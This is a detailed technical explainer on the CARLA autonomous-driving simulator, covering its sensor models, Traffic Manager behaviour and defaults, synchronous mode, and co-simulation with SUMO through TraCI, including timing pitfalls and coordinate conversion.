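Dosovitskiy and colleagues used CARLA to compare three kinds of driving software. One was a modular pipeline, in which a neural network classified each pixel of the camera image as road, lane marking, moving object and so on. Hand-written rules then chose the next points to drive to, and a controller calculated the steering and pedal inputs.

The imitation learning system was a single network that learned to copy a driver. It received the camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". It trained on about 14 hours of driving. A human provided 20% of the demonstrations, and the rest came from a program that could read the exact positions of other road users from the simulator. The team pushed the steering off course at random moments so that the network would also learn to recover.

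The reinforcement learning system learned by trial and error, without demonstrations. It received a reward for speed and progress towards its destination, and penalties for collisions and for driving on the pavement or in the opposite lane. It trained for 10 million simulation steps, equivalent to about 12 days of driving at 10 frames per second.

All three systems trained in Town 1, which had 2.9 kilometres of road. The team tested them there and in the smaller Town 2. In the easiest task, the destination was straight ahead on an empty street. The second task added one turn, the third allowed any destination in town, and the fourth added other cars and pedestrians. The systems could ignore speed limits and traffic lights. A run was successful if the car arrived within the time it would need at 10 km/h, even if it hit something.

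The table gives the percentage of successful runs, in the kinds of weather used for training:

| Task | Modular, Town 1 | Imitation, Town 1 | Reinforcement, Town 1 | Modular, Town 2 | Imitation, Town 2 | Reinforcement, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 98 | 95 | 89 | 92 | 97 | 74 |
| One turn | 82 | 89 | 34 | 61 | 59 | 12 |
| Any destination | 80 | 86 | 14 | 24 | 40 | 3 |
| Any destination, with traffic | 77 | 83 | 7 | 24 | 38 | 2 |

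The driving systems did far worse in a new town than in new weather. In unfamiliar weather in Town 1, the modular pipeline completed 89% of the runs with traffic and the imitation system 82%. The team attributes the difference to training, which covered several kinds of weather but only one town, and to Town 2's different textures and 3D models. The team ran 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

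The success rates also do not reflect the systems' many collisions. In Town 2 with traffic, every system hit another car about once every half kilometre. In Town 1, the imitation system had a higher success rate than the modular pipeline but drove only 3.3 kilometres between such collisions, compared with 16.4 for the pipeline.

These systems are long outdated, and the reinforcement learning result is weak evidence about the method in general. Researchers often train such systems for hundreds of millions of steps and try many settings, but the team could not do this because CARLA was too slow.

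### How CARLA produces a frame

Suppose a client sets the time step to 0.05 seconds, or 20 frames per simulated second. In each frame, the server applies the latest controls, and the physics engine updates every vehicle's motion in five substeps of 0.01 seconds, because physics needs shorter steps than images do. The graphics card draws the scene for each camera, and the server computes the lidar and radar readings. The server then sends everything to the client, labelled with the frame number and the simulated time.

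Camera images often arrive a couple of frames late, so without the labels, the driving software could combine an old image with a new lidar scan.

According to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, simulated speeds become inaccurate when substeps are longer than 0.01 seconds. By default the server computes at most ten substeps per frame, so the time step should not exceed 0.1 seconds.

### Cameras

The 2017 version had an ordinary colour (RGB) camera and two "pseudo-sensors", one for depth and one for object classes. Users can set the colour camera's resolution, field of view, shutter speed, light sensitivity and lens distortion. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists effects that make the image look more like a photograph, including noise, lens flare, glare around bright lights and automatic exposure.

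These effects come from a game engine built to make images that look convincing to players, but a perception network may react to differences that a person would not notice. The noise, for instance, is generic and does not reproduce the behaviour of a particular camera chip. Many real chips also read the image line by line, which makes fast objects look slanted, whereas the standard CARLA camera captures the entire image at one instant.

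The depth camera gives the distance to whatever is visible at each pixel. It stores this distance in the three colour values of the pixel, each between 0 and 255:

distance in metres = 1000 · (R + 256·G + 65,536·B) / 16,777,215

A pixel with R = 0, G = 0 and B = 5 is therefore about 19.5 metres away. No real camera measures distance this way; a stereo camera estimates it from the shift between two images, with errors that grow with distance.

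The segmentation camera colours each pixel by the type of object it shows. The 2017 version distinguished 12 classes, such as road, pavement, vehicle and pedestrian. A later variant, instance segmentation, also gives each object its own number, so two overlapping cars can be told apart. A real car has to infer these labels from the colour image and sometimes gets them wrong. If testers feed the segmentation images directly to the planner, they test it with perfect perception.

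### Lidar

A real lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distances from the time the reflections take to return. CARLA imitates this by ray casting, drawing a straight line from the sensor in the direction of each pulse and finding the first surface the line hits. The default lidar has 32 vertically stacked lasers that rotate ten times a second and produce 56,000 points per second. Its default range is only 10 metres, so in the motorway example the scan would miss the car that cuts in 15 metres ahead unless the tester increased the range.

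Each point also has an intensity, which represents the strength of the reflection. The formula in CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, the sensor's source code, is

I = exp(−a·d)

where d is the distance in metres and a is the loss per metre, by default 0.004. A surface 50 metres away has an intensity of exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. At 100 metres the intensity is 0.67.

CARLA then removes some points to imitate lost reflections. By default it skips 45% of the rays at random, which also saves computing time. Points with an intensity below 0.8, those more than about 56 metres away, may also be removed. The probability rises as the intensity falls and is about 6% at 100 metres. Users can add random errors to the measured distance, but these are off by default, and the direction of each ray is always exact.

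The intensity formula does not include surface properties, so a black car, a white wall and a reflective road sign at the same distance all have the same intensity. Perception software therefore cannot use intensity to distinguish lane markings from asphalt. The code also does not model how rarely real laser pulses return from glass.

The formula also omits weather, so rain in the camera image has no effect on the lidar unless the user changes the loss per metre by hand. In *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues added a physical model of rain to create training data for perception software.

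Simulated lidar intensity is difficult to match to that of a real sensor. In *Real-Time LiDAR Sensor Modeling*, Zhou and Garau Chen (2026) used a CARLA copy of AstaZero, a Swedish proving ground, and lidar recordings from the real site. They added the angle at which the laser meets the surface and the reflectivity of the material to the intensity calculation. This was not enough, because the real sensor processes its readings by a method the manufacturer keeps secret. They then fitted a curve to convert the simulated values into ones like those in the recordings, which made the overall distribution of intensities more similar. Differences remained because the simulated track had a uniform surface, while the real one had gravel, soil and puddles.

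Simulated lidar scans also lack the distortion that movement causes. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the lidar covers half a turn per frame, and CARLA computes all the points as if nothing moved during the frame. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres in that time, so a real scan would be skewed, and the driving software would have to correct it.

### Radar

CARLA added radar in version 0.9.7, in December 2019. The sensor covers a cone 30 degrees wide and reaches 100 metres by default. For each point it returns the distance, two angles and the speed at which the object is approaching. In the cut-in, the points on the other car would show an approach speed of about 8 metres per second, the difference between the two cars' speeds.

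Real radar waves bounce off the road, barriers and other vehicles. These reflections can reveal a car hidden behind another, or produce a ghost object where there is nothing. CARLA's built-in radar measures only what is in its line of sight. A commercial add-on from the engineering software company Ansys simulates multiple bounces and the effect of different materials. Developers need a simulation like this to test how their software handles ghost objects.

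CARLA also simulates satellite positioning and motion sensors. Their random errors are zero by default, so the ego vehicle receives its exact position unless the tester changes the settings.

### Labels at no cost

To train and check perception software, engineers need the correct answer for each image, known as the ground truth. For real recordings, people usually have to draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians, which is slow and expensive. CARLA already has the exact position, size and type of every object, so it can label any number of images without this manual work. The 2017 team, for example, trained its modular pipeline on 2,500 images that CARLA had labelled.

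Ground truth also helps explain failures. If the ego vehicle hits the car that cuts in, the tester can repeat the run and give the planner the true positions of all vehicles. If the ego vehicle then brakes in time, the problem was probably in perception.

Testers need to use the labels with care. The list of vehicles includes those completely hidden behind a lorry, and failing to detect these should not count as a perception error. Lane data can also be wrong, because the sensor that reports when a car crosses a lane marking uses the OpenDRIVE description of the road rather than the visible paint. If the two differ, the sensor may report a crossing where the camera shows no line.

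### Synchronous mode

By default, the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for clients, and the length of each time step depends on how long the previous one took to compute. This is fine for looking around a town but unsuitable for most tests. If the driving software is slow, images pile up, and the software may lose some or mix up data from different moments.

In synchronous mode, the server computes one step and then waits for a signal from the client before computing the next. CARLA's documentation recommends combining this mode with a fixed time step. A variable step would include the time spent waiting and could grow too long for the physics to run properly. If several clients are connected, only one should send the signal.

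Repeatable runs also require both settings, although CARLA has not always been repeatable in practice. In *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance et al. found that vehicles strayed up to 59 centimetres from their average path under some conditions.

Synchronous mode can make driving software look safer than it is, because the simulated world stands still while the software computes. Software that takes half a second to process an image therefore appears to react at once. In the motorway example, a one-second delay more than doubled the necessary braking. Testers who want to include such delays have to add them, for example by holding back each command for the right number of frames.

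### Two engines side by side

CARLA's 2017 design could not have worked with SUMO because the client controlled only one car. Version 0.9.0, released in July 2018, let clients control every vehicle in the simulation. Later that year, version 0.9.1 let users build maps from OpenDRIVE files. Version 0.9.8 added the link to SUMO in March 2020.

CARLA now exists in two versions. Work on the newer one became public in March 2024, when the CARLA team announced on the project's website that it was collaborating with the robotics company Neya Systems. Neya's parent company needed a virtual test site for a US defence research competition on medical triage (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA teams up with Neya Systems to upgrade to Unreal Engine 5*).

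The result was version 0.10.0, released in December 2024 and built on Unreal Engine 5.5. The new engine has more realistic light and reflections, can show much more detail, and simulates suspension better. Roads now have potholes and speed bumps that affect both the vehicles and the sensors. However, many features were missing. According to *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024), users could not change the weather or import OpenDRIVE maps, only one of the old towns was available, and SUMO was among the co-simulations that were "disabled or untested". The version's documentation on traffic simulation covers the Traffic Manager and two tools for scripted scenarios, but not SUMO.

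The older version therefore remains the practical choice for combined tests, and the team has continued to develop it. Version 0.9.16, from September 2025, still uses Unreal Engine 4.26. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) lists support for left-hand traffic, pedestrians in wheelchairs, and a direct connection to ROS 2, software that many robotics developers use to pass messages between programs. Version 0.9.16 was still the latest entry in CARLA's list of releases in April 2026.

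### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Version 0.9.16 can also show scenes reconstructed from real drives. NVIDIA's NuRec software builds a 3D model of the surroundings from a drive's camera and lidar recordings. Its method, Gaussian splatting, represents a scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. To create an image from a new position, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them.

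In the example provided with CARLA, the simulator loads the map and the vehicles, and a separate NuRec program renders the camera images. Developers can move the cameras or send the ego vehicle along a different path. The images can look much more like the original recording than scenes that digital artists build by hand. But the recording contains only what the original car's sensors captured, so errors can appear in the images when the new path is far from the original. NVIDIA offers another model, Fixer, to repair them.

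Reconstruction improves the images but not the behaviour of the other vehicles. The example script replays a recorded scene, so testers who want traffic to react to the ego vehicle still need a driver model. The same release includes Cosmos Transfer1, an NVIDIA model that alters the look of a finished CARLA video to match a text prompt, for example by changing the weather or buildings.

### What the realism costs

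The CARLA team recommends a graphics card with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for version 0.10.0, which reached at most 24 or 25 frames per second in the team's own tests. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, a computer running at 24 frames per second simulates 1.2 seconds of driving each second, which is only slightly faster than real time. At this speed, a hundred computers would need more than ten years to cover the 275 million miles of the RAND calculation.

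Sensors account for much of the computation. CARLA has to draw the scene again for each additional camera. Lidar requires more computation as the number of rays and the detail of the scene increase, as Unity's *What is a LiDAR?* explains for a similar sensor in another game engine. CARLA's default lidar produces 56,000 points per second, but its model of a modern high-resolution lidar, with 128 lasers, can cast about 1.5 million rays.

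CARLA simulates physics even for background vehicles, which need no sensors. With the settings above, it computes 100 physics substeps per simulated second, including the wheels and suspension of every car, and it also has to draw the cars in view. SUMO covers the same second in a single step by default. This extra computation is why CARLA cannot fill a city with traffic as SUMO can.

Users can save time by switching off rendering, but then the cameras produce no images. Since version 0.9.14, from December 2022, they can also spread the work over several graphics cards. This helps mainly with sensors and does little to reduce the time needed to compute the physics of each additional vehicle.

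## CARLA's Traffic Manager: how its own background vehicles drive

A tester creates background traffic with CARLA's Traffic Manager by placing cars on the map and switching them to autopilot. The module then sends each car throttle, brake and steering commands, just as the driving software does for the ego vehicle. Its aim is to fill the simulation with realistic urban traffic, according to its manual, *Traffic Manager*. The manual describes the design in general terms, while the exact rules and numbers are in the source code, which the developers were still revising in 2026.

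### One control cycle

Suppose a background car is travelling at 10 metres per second along a city street. In every time step, the Traffic Manager runs the same sequence for this car and every other car on autopilot.

The Traffic Manager begins by copying the position, speed and size of every vehicle and pedestrian, and the state of the traffic lights, from the server into a cache. The later stages read this cache instead of sending slow requests to the server. The cache includes the ego vehicle, which the Traffic Manager does not control but its vehicles have to avoid.

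The module then gives each car a path, which is a list of the points it will pass next. These points, called waypoints, come from a network that the module uses to store the map. The list covers more distance at higher speeds. At a junction, the module picks one of the possible directions at random.

To find conflicts, the module extends the car's outline forward along the path, which produces a strip as wide as the car. An earlier version of the code, CARLA's *CollisionStage.cpp*, calculates the length of the strip in metres as

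length = 2.5 + (0.36·v)²

where v is the speed in metres per second. The strip is about 15.5 metres long at 10 metres per second and 54 metres long at 20. The squared term equals the distance a car needs to stop if it brakes at about 3.9 metres per second squared, so the strip roughly covers the braking distance.

If the strips of two cars touch, one car has to give way. A car gives way if the other car is already in its strip, which is how it follows a vehicle in the same lane. If neither car is in the other's strip, the one closer to the other's path goes first. Traffic law does not affect this comparison. The module enlarges a pedestrian's outline by the distance the pedestrian walks in 1.5 seconds.

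The next stage deals with traffic lights and junctions. Cars stop at red and yellow lights. At a junction without lights, CARLA's *TrafficLightStage.cpp* puts them in a queue in order of arrival. Each car must stop completely, wait at least two seconds and reach the front of the queue before going. The next car waits until the first has left the junction. This resembles the all-way stops common in North America, but the module applies it to every junction without lights.

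The module sets the car's speed in CARLA's *MotionPlanStage.cpp*, starting from the car's target speed and lowering it where necessary. On bends, it limits sideways acceleration to 3 metres per second squared, which allows about 21 km/h on a curve with a radius of 11 metres. As the car approaches a traffic light, its target falls towards 15 km/h, even if the light is green. An ego vehicle that follows a background car through a green light may therefore have to brake for no reason a human driver would recognise. Behind a slower vehicle, the target becomes that vehicle's speed, and if the remaining margin falls below 20 centimetres, the module brakes fully.

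A controller turns the target speed and path into pedal and steering commands. The module can also operate the car's lights, but it leaves them unchanged unless the tester switches this function on. By default, background cars therefore brake without brake lights and turn without indicators, so driving software that uses these signals in the camera image gets no warning. Finally, the module sends all the commands to the server in one batch, and they take effect in the same frame.

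### How the PID controller works

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller moves a quantity, such as a car's speed, toward a target value. The proportional part grows with the current error, which is the difference between the actual and target values. The integral part adds up past errors, so a small but persistent error, such as one caused by a hill, eventually produces a stronger correction. The derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing and reduces overshooting.

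CARLA's *PIDController.h*, from 2020, calculates the pedal command as

u = K_P·e + K_I·(e + e_prev)·Δt + K_D·(e − e_prev)/Δt

where e is the speed error as a fraction of the target speed, e_prev is the error in the previous step and Δt is 0.05 seconds. A positive u becomes throttle, up to 0.85, and a negative u becomes braking, up to 0.7. Only an emergency stop uses the full brake.

In 2026, CARLA's *Constants.h* sets K_P to 12, K_I to 0.05 and K_D to 0.02 for speeds up to 60 km/h. If the target is 10 metres per second and the car's speed has just risen from 9.4 to 9.5, the error has fallen from 0.06 to 0.05. The proportional term is 0.6, the integral term 0.0003 and the derivative term −0.004, so the throttle is about 0.6.

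The integral term is tiny because it sums only the last two errors, so a car settles slightly below its target speed. For example, a car that needs a throttle of 0.3 to hold its speed will travel about 2.5% too slowly.

The 2020 version used the same kind of formula for steering, where the error was the angle between the car's heading and the direction to a point further along its path. The 2026 version steers towards a point about one second ahead, between 3 and 10 metres away, and uses the car's wheelbase to calculate the required steering angle.

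### The defaults at a roundabout

*Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving* describes giving way as one of the most common manoeuvres for an automated vehicle in daily traffic. A roundabout is a good place to test it, because entering cars normally have to give way to those already inside. But three of the Traffic Manager's defaults affect such a test.

Background cars have no destination, so they drive around the map endlessly and choose a direction at random at each junction. If leaving and continuing are equally likely at every exit, one car in sixteen will pass all four exits of an ordinary roundabout and complete a full lap, which real drivers seldom do. A tester also cannot create a morning rush from north to south by setting the demand, because the number of cars that reach the roundabout depends on the map and on chance. CARLA's *TrafficManagerLocal.cpp*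 has functions that give individual cars a path or route, but someone has to supply one for each car.

The manual gives the default target speed as 70% of the speed limit. With a limit of 30 km/h, cars in the roundabout would drive at 21 km/h, and a 20-metre gap between them would last 3.4 seconds instead of 2.4, giving the ego vehicle more time to enter than in ordinary traffic. But the 2026 code sets the initial reduction to zero, which suggests that cars now aim for the full limit. The example script for generating traffic sets the reduction to 30%. A sample file for OpenCDA, a test platform that can use either the Traffic Manager or SUMO, sets it to −100%, so cars aim for twice the speed limit. Because configurations vary so widely, it is safest to set the value explicitly and report it with the results.

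The third default is that cars go through junctions in order of arrival. According to the manual, a car inside a roundabout may yield to one trying to enter. This happens regularly if the map represents each entry as a junction without lights, because a circulating car stops before the entry and, if another car reached the junction first, waits for that car to go.

Only cars on autopilot can join this queue, so the ego vehicle is not in it. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to enter a roundabout and a circulating car stops in front of it. Driving software that enters too aggressively may then avoid a collision in the simulation, although a real driver would have kept going.

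The opposite problem arises when the ego vehicle is circulating and a background car is waiting to enter. After its two seconds, the background car may go unless the collision check stops it. In the earlier version of that check, the ego vehicle has no strip ahead of it because the module does not have its planned path. The waiting car's strip is only 2.5 metres long unless the tester has set a larger following distance. The car can therefore pull out directly in front of the ego vehicle. A tester who counts collisions at a roundabout needs to check which vehicle had right of way in each one.

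If the roundabout jams, CARLA's *ALSM.cpp* deletes background cars that have hardly moved for 90 seconds, or 180 seconds at a red light. It removes at most one car every 10 seconds. Like SUMO's teleporting, this can clear a jam that the driving software should have had to deal with.

### Making single cars reckless

The Traffic Manager's settings can apply to a single car, so a tester can put one dangerous driver among many careful ones. The manual's example is a car that ignores all traffic lights, leaves no safety distance and drives 20% above the speed limit. Other settings make a car ignore stop signs, pedestrians or all other vehicles. The tester can also switch off collision avoidance between two particular vehicles, so that a background car ignores the ego vehicle but still avoids other traffic.

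The speed setting is a percentage reduction from the speed limit. A value of 80 makes the car drive at 20% of the limit, and −20 makes it drive 20% faster than the limit. CARLA's manual for version 0.9.8 incorrectly described a value of 80 as driving at 80% of the limit.

The safety distance mainly sets the gap between stopped cars. Even with a safety distance of zero, a background car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to match the speed of the vehicle ahead when they are about 15 metres apart, so lowering this setting alone will not make the car tailgate.

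The module draws a new random number in every time step, not once per red light, to decide whether a car ignores the light. With the probability set to 50%, the car brakes fully in some steps and accelerates in others, so it is likely to jerk forward into the junction. Values of 0 and 100% avoid this.

A forced lane change is the easiest way to create the motorway cut-in from the earlier sections. The Traffic Manager carries out this command even if it could cause a collision, so the car will move into the 15-metre gap that SUMO's default drivers would refuse. The car also steers into the other lane, which gives the ego vehicle's perception system a sideways movement to detect. In SUMO's default model, the car would be in the new lane one time step later.

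### Hybrid physics mode

In hybrid physics mode, which is off by default, CARLA saves time by computing suspension and tyre forces only for cars within 50 metres of the ego vehicle. The Traffic Manager teleports the others a short distance along their paths in each step. The tester has to give the ego vehicle the role name "hero", because without a vehicle of that name all background cars teleport.

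In the 2026 code, a distant, teleported car stops instantly at a red light, and once it is free to go, it moves at its target speed in the next step. This is cruder than the manual's description, in which simple acceleration calculations keep the teleported cars' speeds realistic.

A radius of 50 metres is enough for slow city traffic but too small for a motorway. An ego vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second needs almost 100 metres to stop if it brakes at 4.6 metres per second squared. So it has to respond to cars that are still teleporting, and their abrupt stops could affect its braking. The tester can set a larger radius, but this requires more computation.

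The speed of distant cars in hybrid mode also depends on the time step, because in each step the code moves them by their target speed multiplied by 0.05 seconds. If the tester runs CARLA in synchronous mode with steps of 0.1 seconds, a car with a target speed of 10 metres per second advances only half a metre per step, so its true speed is 5 metres per second. The module still records its speed as 10 and gives it that speed when it comes within the radius, so the car would suddenly double its speed 50 metres from the ego vehicle.

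On CARLA's largest maps, distant cars can become dormant. The tester can set the Traffic Manager to put them back on the road near the ego vehicle, for example between 25 and 700 metres away. This keeps traffic around the ego vehicle without simulating an entire city, but a camera may record a car suddenly appearing.

### From version 0.9.8 to 2026

In version 0.9.8, from March 2020, the developers had disabled the Traffic Manager's lane changes because they caused collisions and then jams. CARLA's manual for 0.9.9 already describes hybrid physics mode.

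In *release 0.9.10* (2020), the CARLA team introduced a thorough revision of the Traffic Manager, which they called "TM 2.0". The changelog also lists support for dead-end roads and a deterministic mode for repeatable traffic. The manual for the revised design describes the shared cache and the single batch of commands, and gives the physics radius as 70 metres, which the developers later reduced to 50. In *release 0.9.13* (2021), the team announced more realistic behaviour at intersections, but the current manual still contains the warning about roundabouts.

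The 2026 code mostly improves how the vehicles move. According to comments in the code, lorries 8.5 metres long used to stray into the neighbouring lane whenever they turned at a junction, so the module now adjusts its steering to the length of the vehicle. A car stuck against an obstacle for three seconds now reverses and manoeuvres itself free.

Another fix is for slow computers. CARLA's developers had tuned the controller for steps of 0.05 seconds, but outside synchronous mode the steps get longer when the server is busy. On one map, they found that cars drove steadily at 19 frames per second, but at 11 their steering swung from full left to full right. The controller now measures the length of each step and compensates. Version 0.9.16, from September 2025, may not have these fixes, so testers using it should check that their background cars keep to their lanes.

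According to the comments, many of the values come from trial runs on CARLA's own maps. None of the comments refers to recordings of human drivers. The revisions make the cars better at following a lane, but they are not evidence that the cars behave like human drivers when they meet another car.

### Traffic Manager or SUMO

The two kinds of traffic differ in these ways:

| | Traffic Manager | SUMO |
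|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Random at each junction, unless the tester supplies a path | Every vehicle has a route or a destination |
| Junctions without lights | One car at a time, in order of arrival | Priority rules from the road network |
| Driver variety | Same settings for all cars, unless the tester changes them | Random differences in desired speed and driving |
| Number of vehicles | 50 in the manual's example; each one adds physics to compute | Thousands, up to the traffic of a city |
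| Physical motion | Tyres, suspension and steering | Speed and lane set directly |

The main advantage of CARLA's cars is that they obey the same physics as the ego vehicle. They need time to steer into another lane, and on a slippery road they can skid. A collision pushes both vehicles, whereas SUMO by default teleports one of them away. This matters most when the test involves cameras or lidar and the decisive events happen within a few dozen metres and a few seconds.

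SUMO is the better choice when the result depends on how much traffic there is and where it is going. Its vehicles queue at busy junctions and follow plausible routes through a city, and a tester can raise the demand to see how the ego vehicle performs. At the roundabout, SUMO also has the advantage that entering cars wait for a gap, as they should. Its vehicles' physical motion is simpler, but a test of whether the ego vehicle gives way correctly depends more on the other drivers' decisions than on the physics of their cars.

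### When a script works better

Neither kind of traffic is convenient when a tester needs a specific event at a set time. Even forcing a lane change requires code that waits for the right gap.

Scenario Runner, which users install separately from CARLA, is made for such tests. According to CARLA's overview of traffic simulation, it includes ready-made scenarios and lets users write their own in Python or the OpenSCENARIO 1.0 standard. A scenario consists of actions and the conditions that trigger them. For the cut-in, the other car could change lanes at 22 metres per second when the ego vehicle is 15 metres behind it. Scenario Runner also starts its own Traffic Manager, so the scripted car can drive among ordinary background traffic.

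Scripts can also control the surroundings. In *11.12 Signalized T-intersection*, an example from ASAM, which publishes OpenSCENARIO, the traffic lights change when a car comes close to the stop line. If the lights ran on a fixed timer, a tester would have to run the approach many times to get them to change at that moment.

Users can also record a scripted run and calculate new measures from it later without simulating it again. To create many variations of an event, they can use Scenic, a programming language in which a single description can specify a range of values, such as a gap of 10 to 20 metres. Scenic then generates a different version of the scene for each run.

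## 2020: the official link between SUMO and CARLA, step by step

The official link between SUMO and CARLA is a Python script, run_synchronization.py, that runs alongside both simulators. At every time step, it copies the positions of SUMO's vehicles into CARLA and those of CARLA's vehicles into SUMO. SUMO's drivers can then react to the ego vehicle, and its sensors can detect SUMO's cars. The script controls SUMO through the Traffic Control Interface (TraCI).

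### TraCI

Axel Wegener and colleagues presented TraCI in 2008 to connect traffic simulators to radio network simulators. At the time, researchers who studied messages between cars usually recorded the traffic first and loaded the recording into the network simulator, so the simulated drivers could not respond to warnings. With TraCI, an outside program could change the drivers' behaviour during the run.

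In SUMO's *TraCI*, SUMO is the server and the outside program is its client. SUMO loads the road network and the traffic, then waits for the client to connect. Each time the client requests a step, SUMO simulates one time step and returns control to the client. Between steps, the client can read values such as a vehicle's position and speed, and change others, such as its route or target speed. If several clients connect, SUMO waits until all of them have requested the next step.

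The client uses the moveToXY command to put the ego vehicle among SUMO's traffic. According to SUMO's *Change Vehicle State*, this command moves the middle of a vehicle's front bumper to the given coordinates and turns the vehicle to the given angle. In the command's basic setting, SUMO puts the vehicle on the closest lane and reports an error if there is no suitable road within 100 metres. The link uses another setting, which keeps the exact position, because an ego vehicle may straddle a lane marking or leave the road.

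### Unity first, then CARLA

Researchers at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics had connected SUMO to the Unity game engine before CARLA had its own link to SUMO. BME Traffic Lab's *SUMO & Unity 3D* (2023) provides their example code, in which a Python server passes data between the two programs in real time. Unity is a general-purpose engine and lacks CARLA's ready-made towns and sensors.

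CARLA added a built-in link to SUMO in March 2020. *CARLA 0.9.8 release* (sergi-e, 2020) calls it experimental and warns that the team had tested it thoroughly only in Town01. A vehicle created in either simulator also appeared in the other. Six weeks later, *CARLA 0.9.9 release* (sergi-e, 2020) added shared traffic lights, a tool for converting maps, and examples for Town04 and Town05.

Other researchers were building their own links at the time. *Cooperative Perception with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Connected Vehicles* (2020) describes a tool called *SUMO-CARLA Bridge*, which converts the paths of SUMO's vehicles into CARLA's format. This is enough to make SUMO's traffic appear in CARLA's camera images. A closed-loop test must also send the ego vehicle's position back to SUMO, or the car behind will not brake when the ego vehicle does.

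### One cycle of the script

*Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety* (2025) describes a typical set-up. The tester starts CARLA, converts its map into a SUMO network, loads it into SUMO, and creates the background vehicles in SUMO and the ego vehicle in CARLA. The script puts CARLA into synchronous mode, so neither simulator can run ahead of the other. Both use a time step of 0.05 seconds unless the tester changes it.

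In each cycle, the script first advances SUMO by one step, and SUMO moves its vehicles by its usual car-following and lane-changing rules. The script then identifies the vehicles that have just entered the network and those that have reached their destinations.

For each new vehicle, the script chooses a CARLA model, creates it and switches off its physics. It deletes the CARLA copies of vehicles that have arrived. For all the others, it converts the position and angle from SUMO and applies them to the copy. If SUMO controls the traffic lights, the script copies their colours as well.

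CARLA then advances one step. Its physics engine moves the ego vehicle according to the latest steering and pedal commands, and the sensors record the scene with SUMO's cars at their new positions.

The last part of the cycle runs from CARLA to SUMO. The script looks for vehicles in CARLA that did not come from SUMO, including the ego vehicle and any cars driven by the Traffic Manager or a scenario script. It creates a counterpart for each in SUMO and places it with moveToXY. It also keeps a list of which vehicle corresponds to which, so that it doesn't treat its own copies as new vehicles and copy them back.

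Some projects only need to copy vehicles from SUMO into CARLA. In *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), roadside cameras in CARLA capture SUMO's traffic, and CARLA has no vehicles of its own to copy back. The run pauses noticeably while the software processes the camera images, but the two simulators stay synchronised because both wait for the processing to finish.

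### Delays and double steps

SUMO carries out moveToXY only after it has moved its own vehicles. The position that the script sends at the end of one cycle therefore takes effect during the next, and SUMO's copy of the ego vehicle is always one step behind. At 15 metres per second, the copy is 0.75 metres too far back. If the ego vehicle brakes, the simulated driver behind it begins to respond about two steps (0.1 seconds) later, which is still much faster than a human would.

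A more serious timing error occurs when a second program also advances CARLA's simulation. In *Constructing a Digital Twin of a Physical Testbed*, Thomas, Gedela and colleagues (2026) connected the open-source driving software Autoware to the two simulators. Autoware's connection to CARLA and the SUMO script each requested a CARLA step in every cycle, so CARLA's clock ran 1.92 times as fast as SUMO's. After 250 seconds of SUMO time, the two clocks were 230 seconds apart.

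In such a run, the ego vehicle has almost twice as much time as the other drivers to brake or complete a turn. Thomas and colleagues fixed this by disabling the steps in Autoware's connection, and the clocks then matched throughout a run of 5,000 steps. Comparing the two clocks after a minute of simulation is an easy way to find this error.

The two simulators also need the same step length. If the tester runs CARLA at 0.1 seconds per step and SUMO computes two 0.05-second steps for each CARLA step, the ego vehicle can disappear from SUMO. The moveToXY command may replace the vehicle's route with the single edge it is on, and SUMO removes a vehicle that reaches the end of its route unless another moveToXY command arrives in the same step.

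### Matching the maps

Both simulators need a map of the same roads. Testers usually convert CARLA's OpenDRIVE file with netconvert_carla.py, a script that comes with CARLA. The script runs SUMO's netconvert to build the roads without traffic lights, then adds the lights one by one from the definitions in the OpenDRIVE file. Testers can use NETEDIT, SUMO's network editor, to correct the result and add routes and traffic.

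Converting a map from SUMO to CARLA is less reliable. Ovsenjak (2022), in *Carla Simulator Support for SUMO generated opendrive files*, reported that CARLA could not read an OpenDRIVE file that netconvert had exported. Even a readable file would contain only the roads, so someone would have to add the buildings, trees and signs that should appear in camera images. For a real location, testers often build the map in RoadRunner, a commercial map editor, and export it for both simulators.

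A converted map can still differ from the original at junctions. *Dangerously Driven Cars Need to Go First* (2023) used SUMO to place vehicles in CARLA. It found that this worked well, but the traffic looked unrealistic because SUMO did not support the map's complex junctions. The project switched to RoadRunner's scenario editor, where vehicles ignored traffic lights and yield signs.

Height is another common source of errors. The script passes on the height that SUMO reports, which is correct if the SUMO network came from a CARLA map with elevation. A network from OpenStreetMap is usually flat. On a road that rises by 5%, a car from a flat network would be 10 metres below the surface after 200 metres, where neither the camera nor the lidar could detect it. *Elevation Aware 2D/3D Co-simulation Framework for Large-scale Traffic Flow* (2025) solves this by looking up each vehicle's height on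 a three-dimensional road network at every step.

### Converting the coordinates

SUMO and CARLA describe a vehicle's position and heading differently. Jakob (2018) confirms in *FCD* that SUMO always reports the middle of the front bumper, whereas the script positions a CARLA vehicle by its centre. SUMO's y axis points north, but CARLA's points south because CARLA uses a left-handed system in which y points right when x points forward (*Coordinates and transformations*). SUMO measures angles clockwise from north, while a CARLA vehicle with an angle of zero faces east.

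Let L be the vehicle's length, θ (theta) its angle in SUMO, and o_x and o_y the map offset, which is the distance by which netconvert shifted the map. The position in CARLA is then

x_CARLA = x_SUMO − (L/2)·sin θ − o_x

y_CARLA = −(y_SUMO − (L/2)·cos θ − o_y)

and the angle is θ − 90°. The terms with L/2 move the reference point back from the bumper to the centre, and the minus sign in front of the second bracket reverses the y axis.

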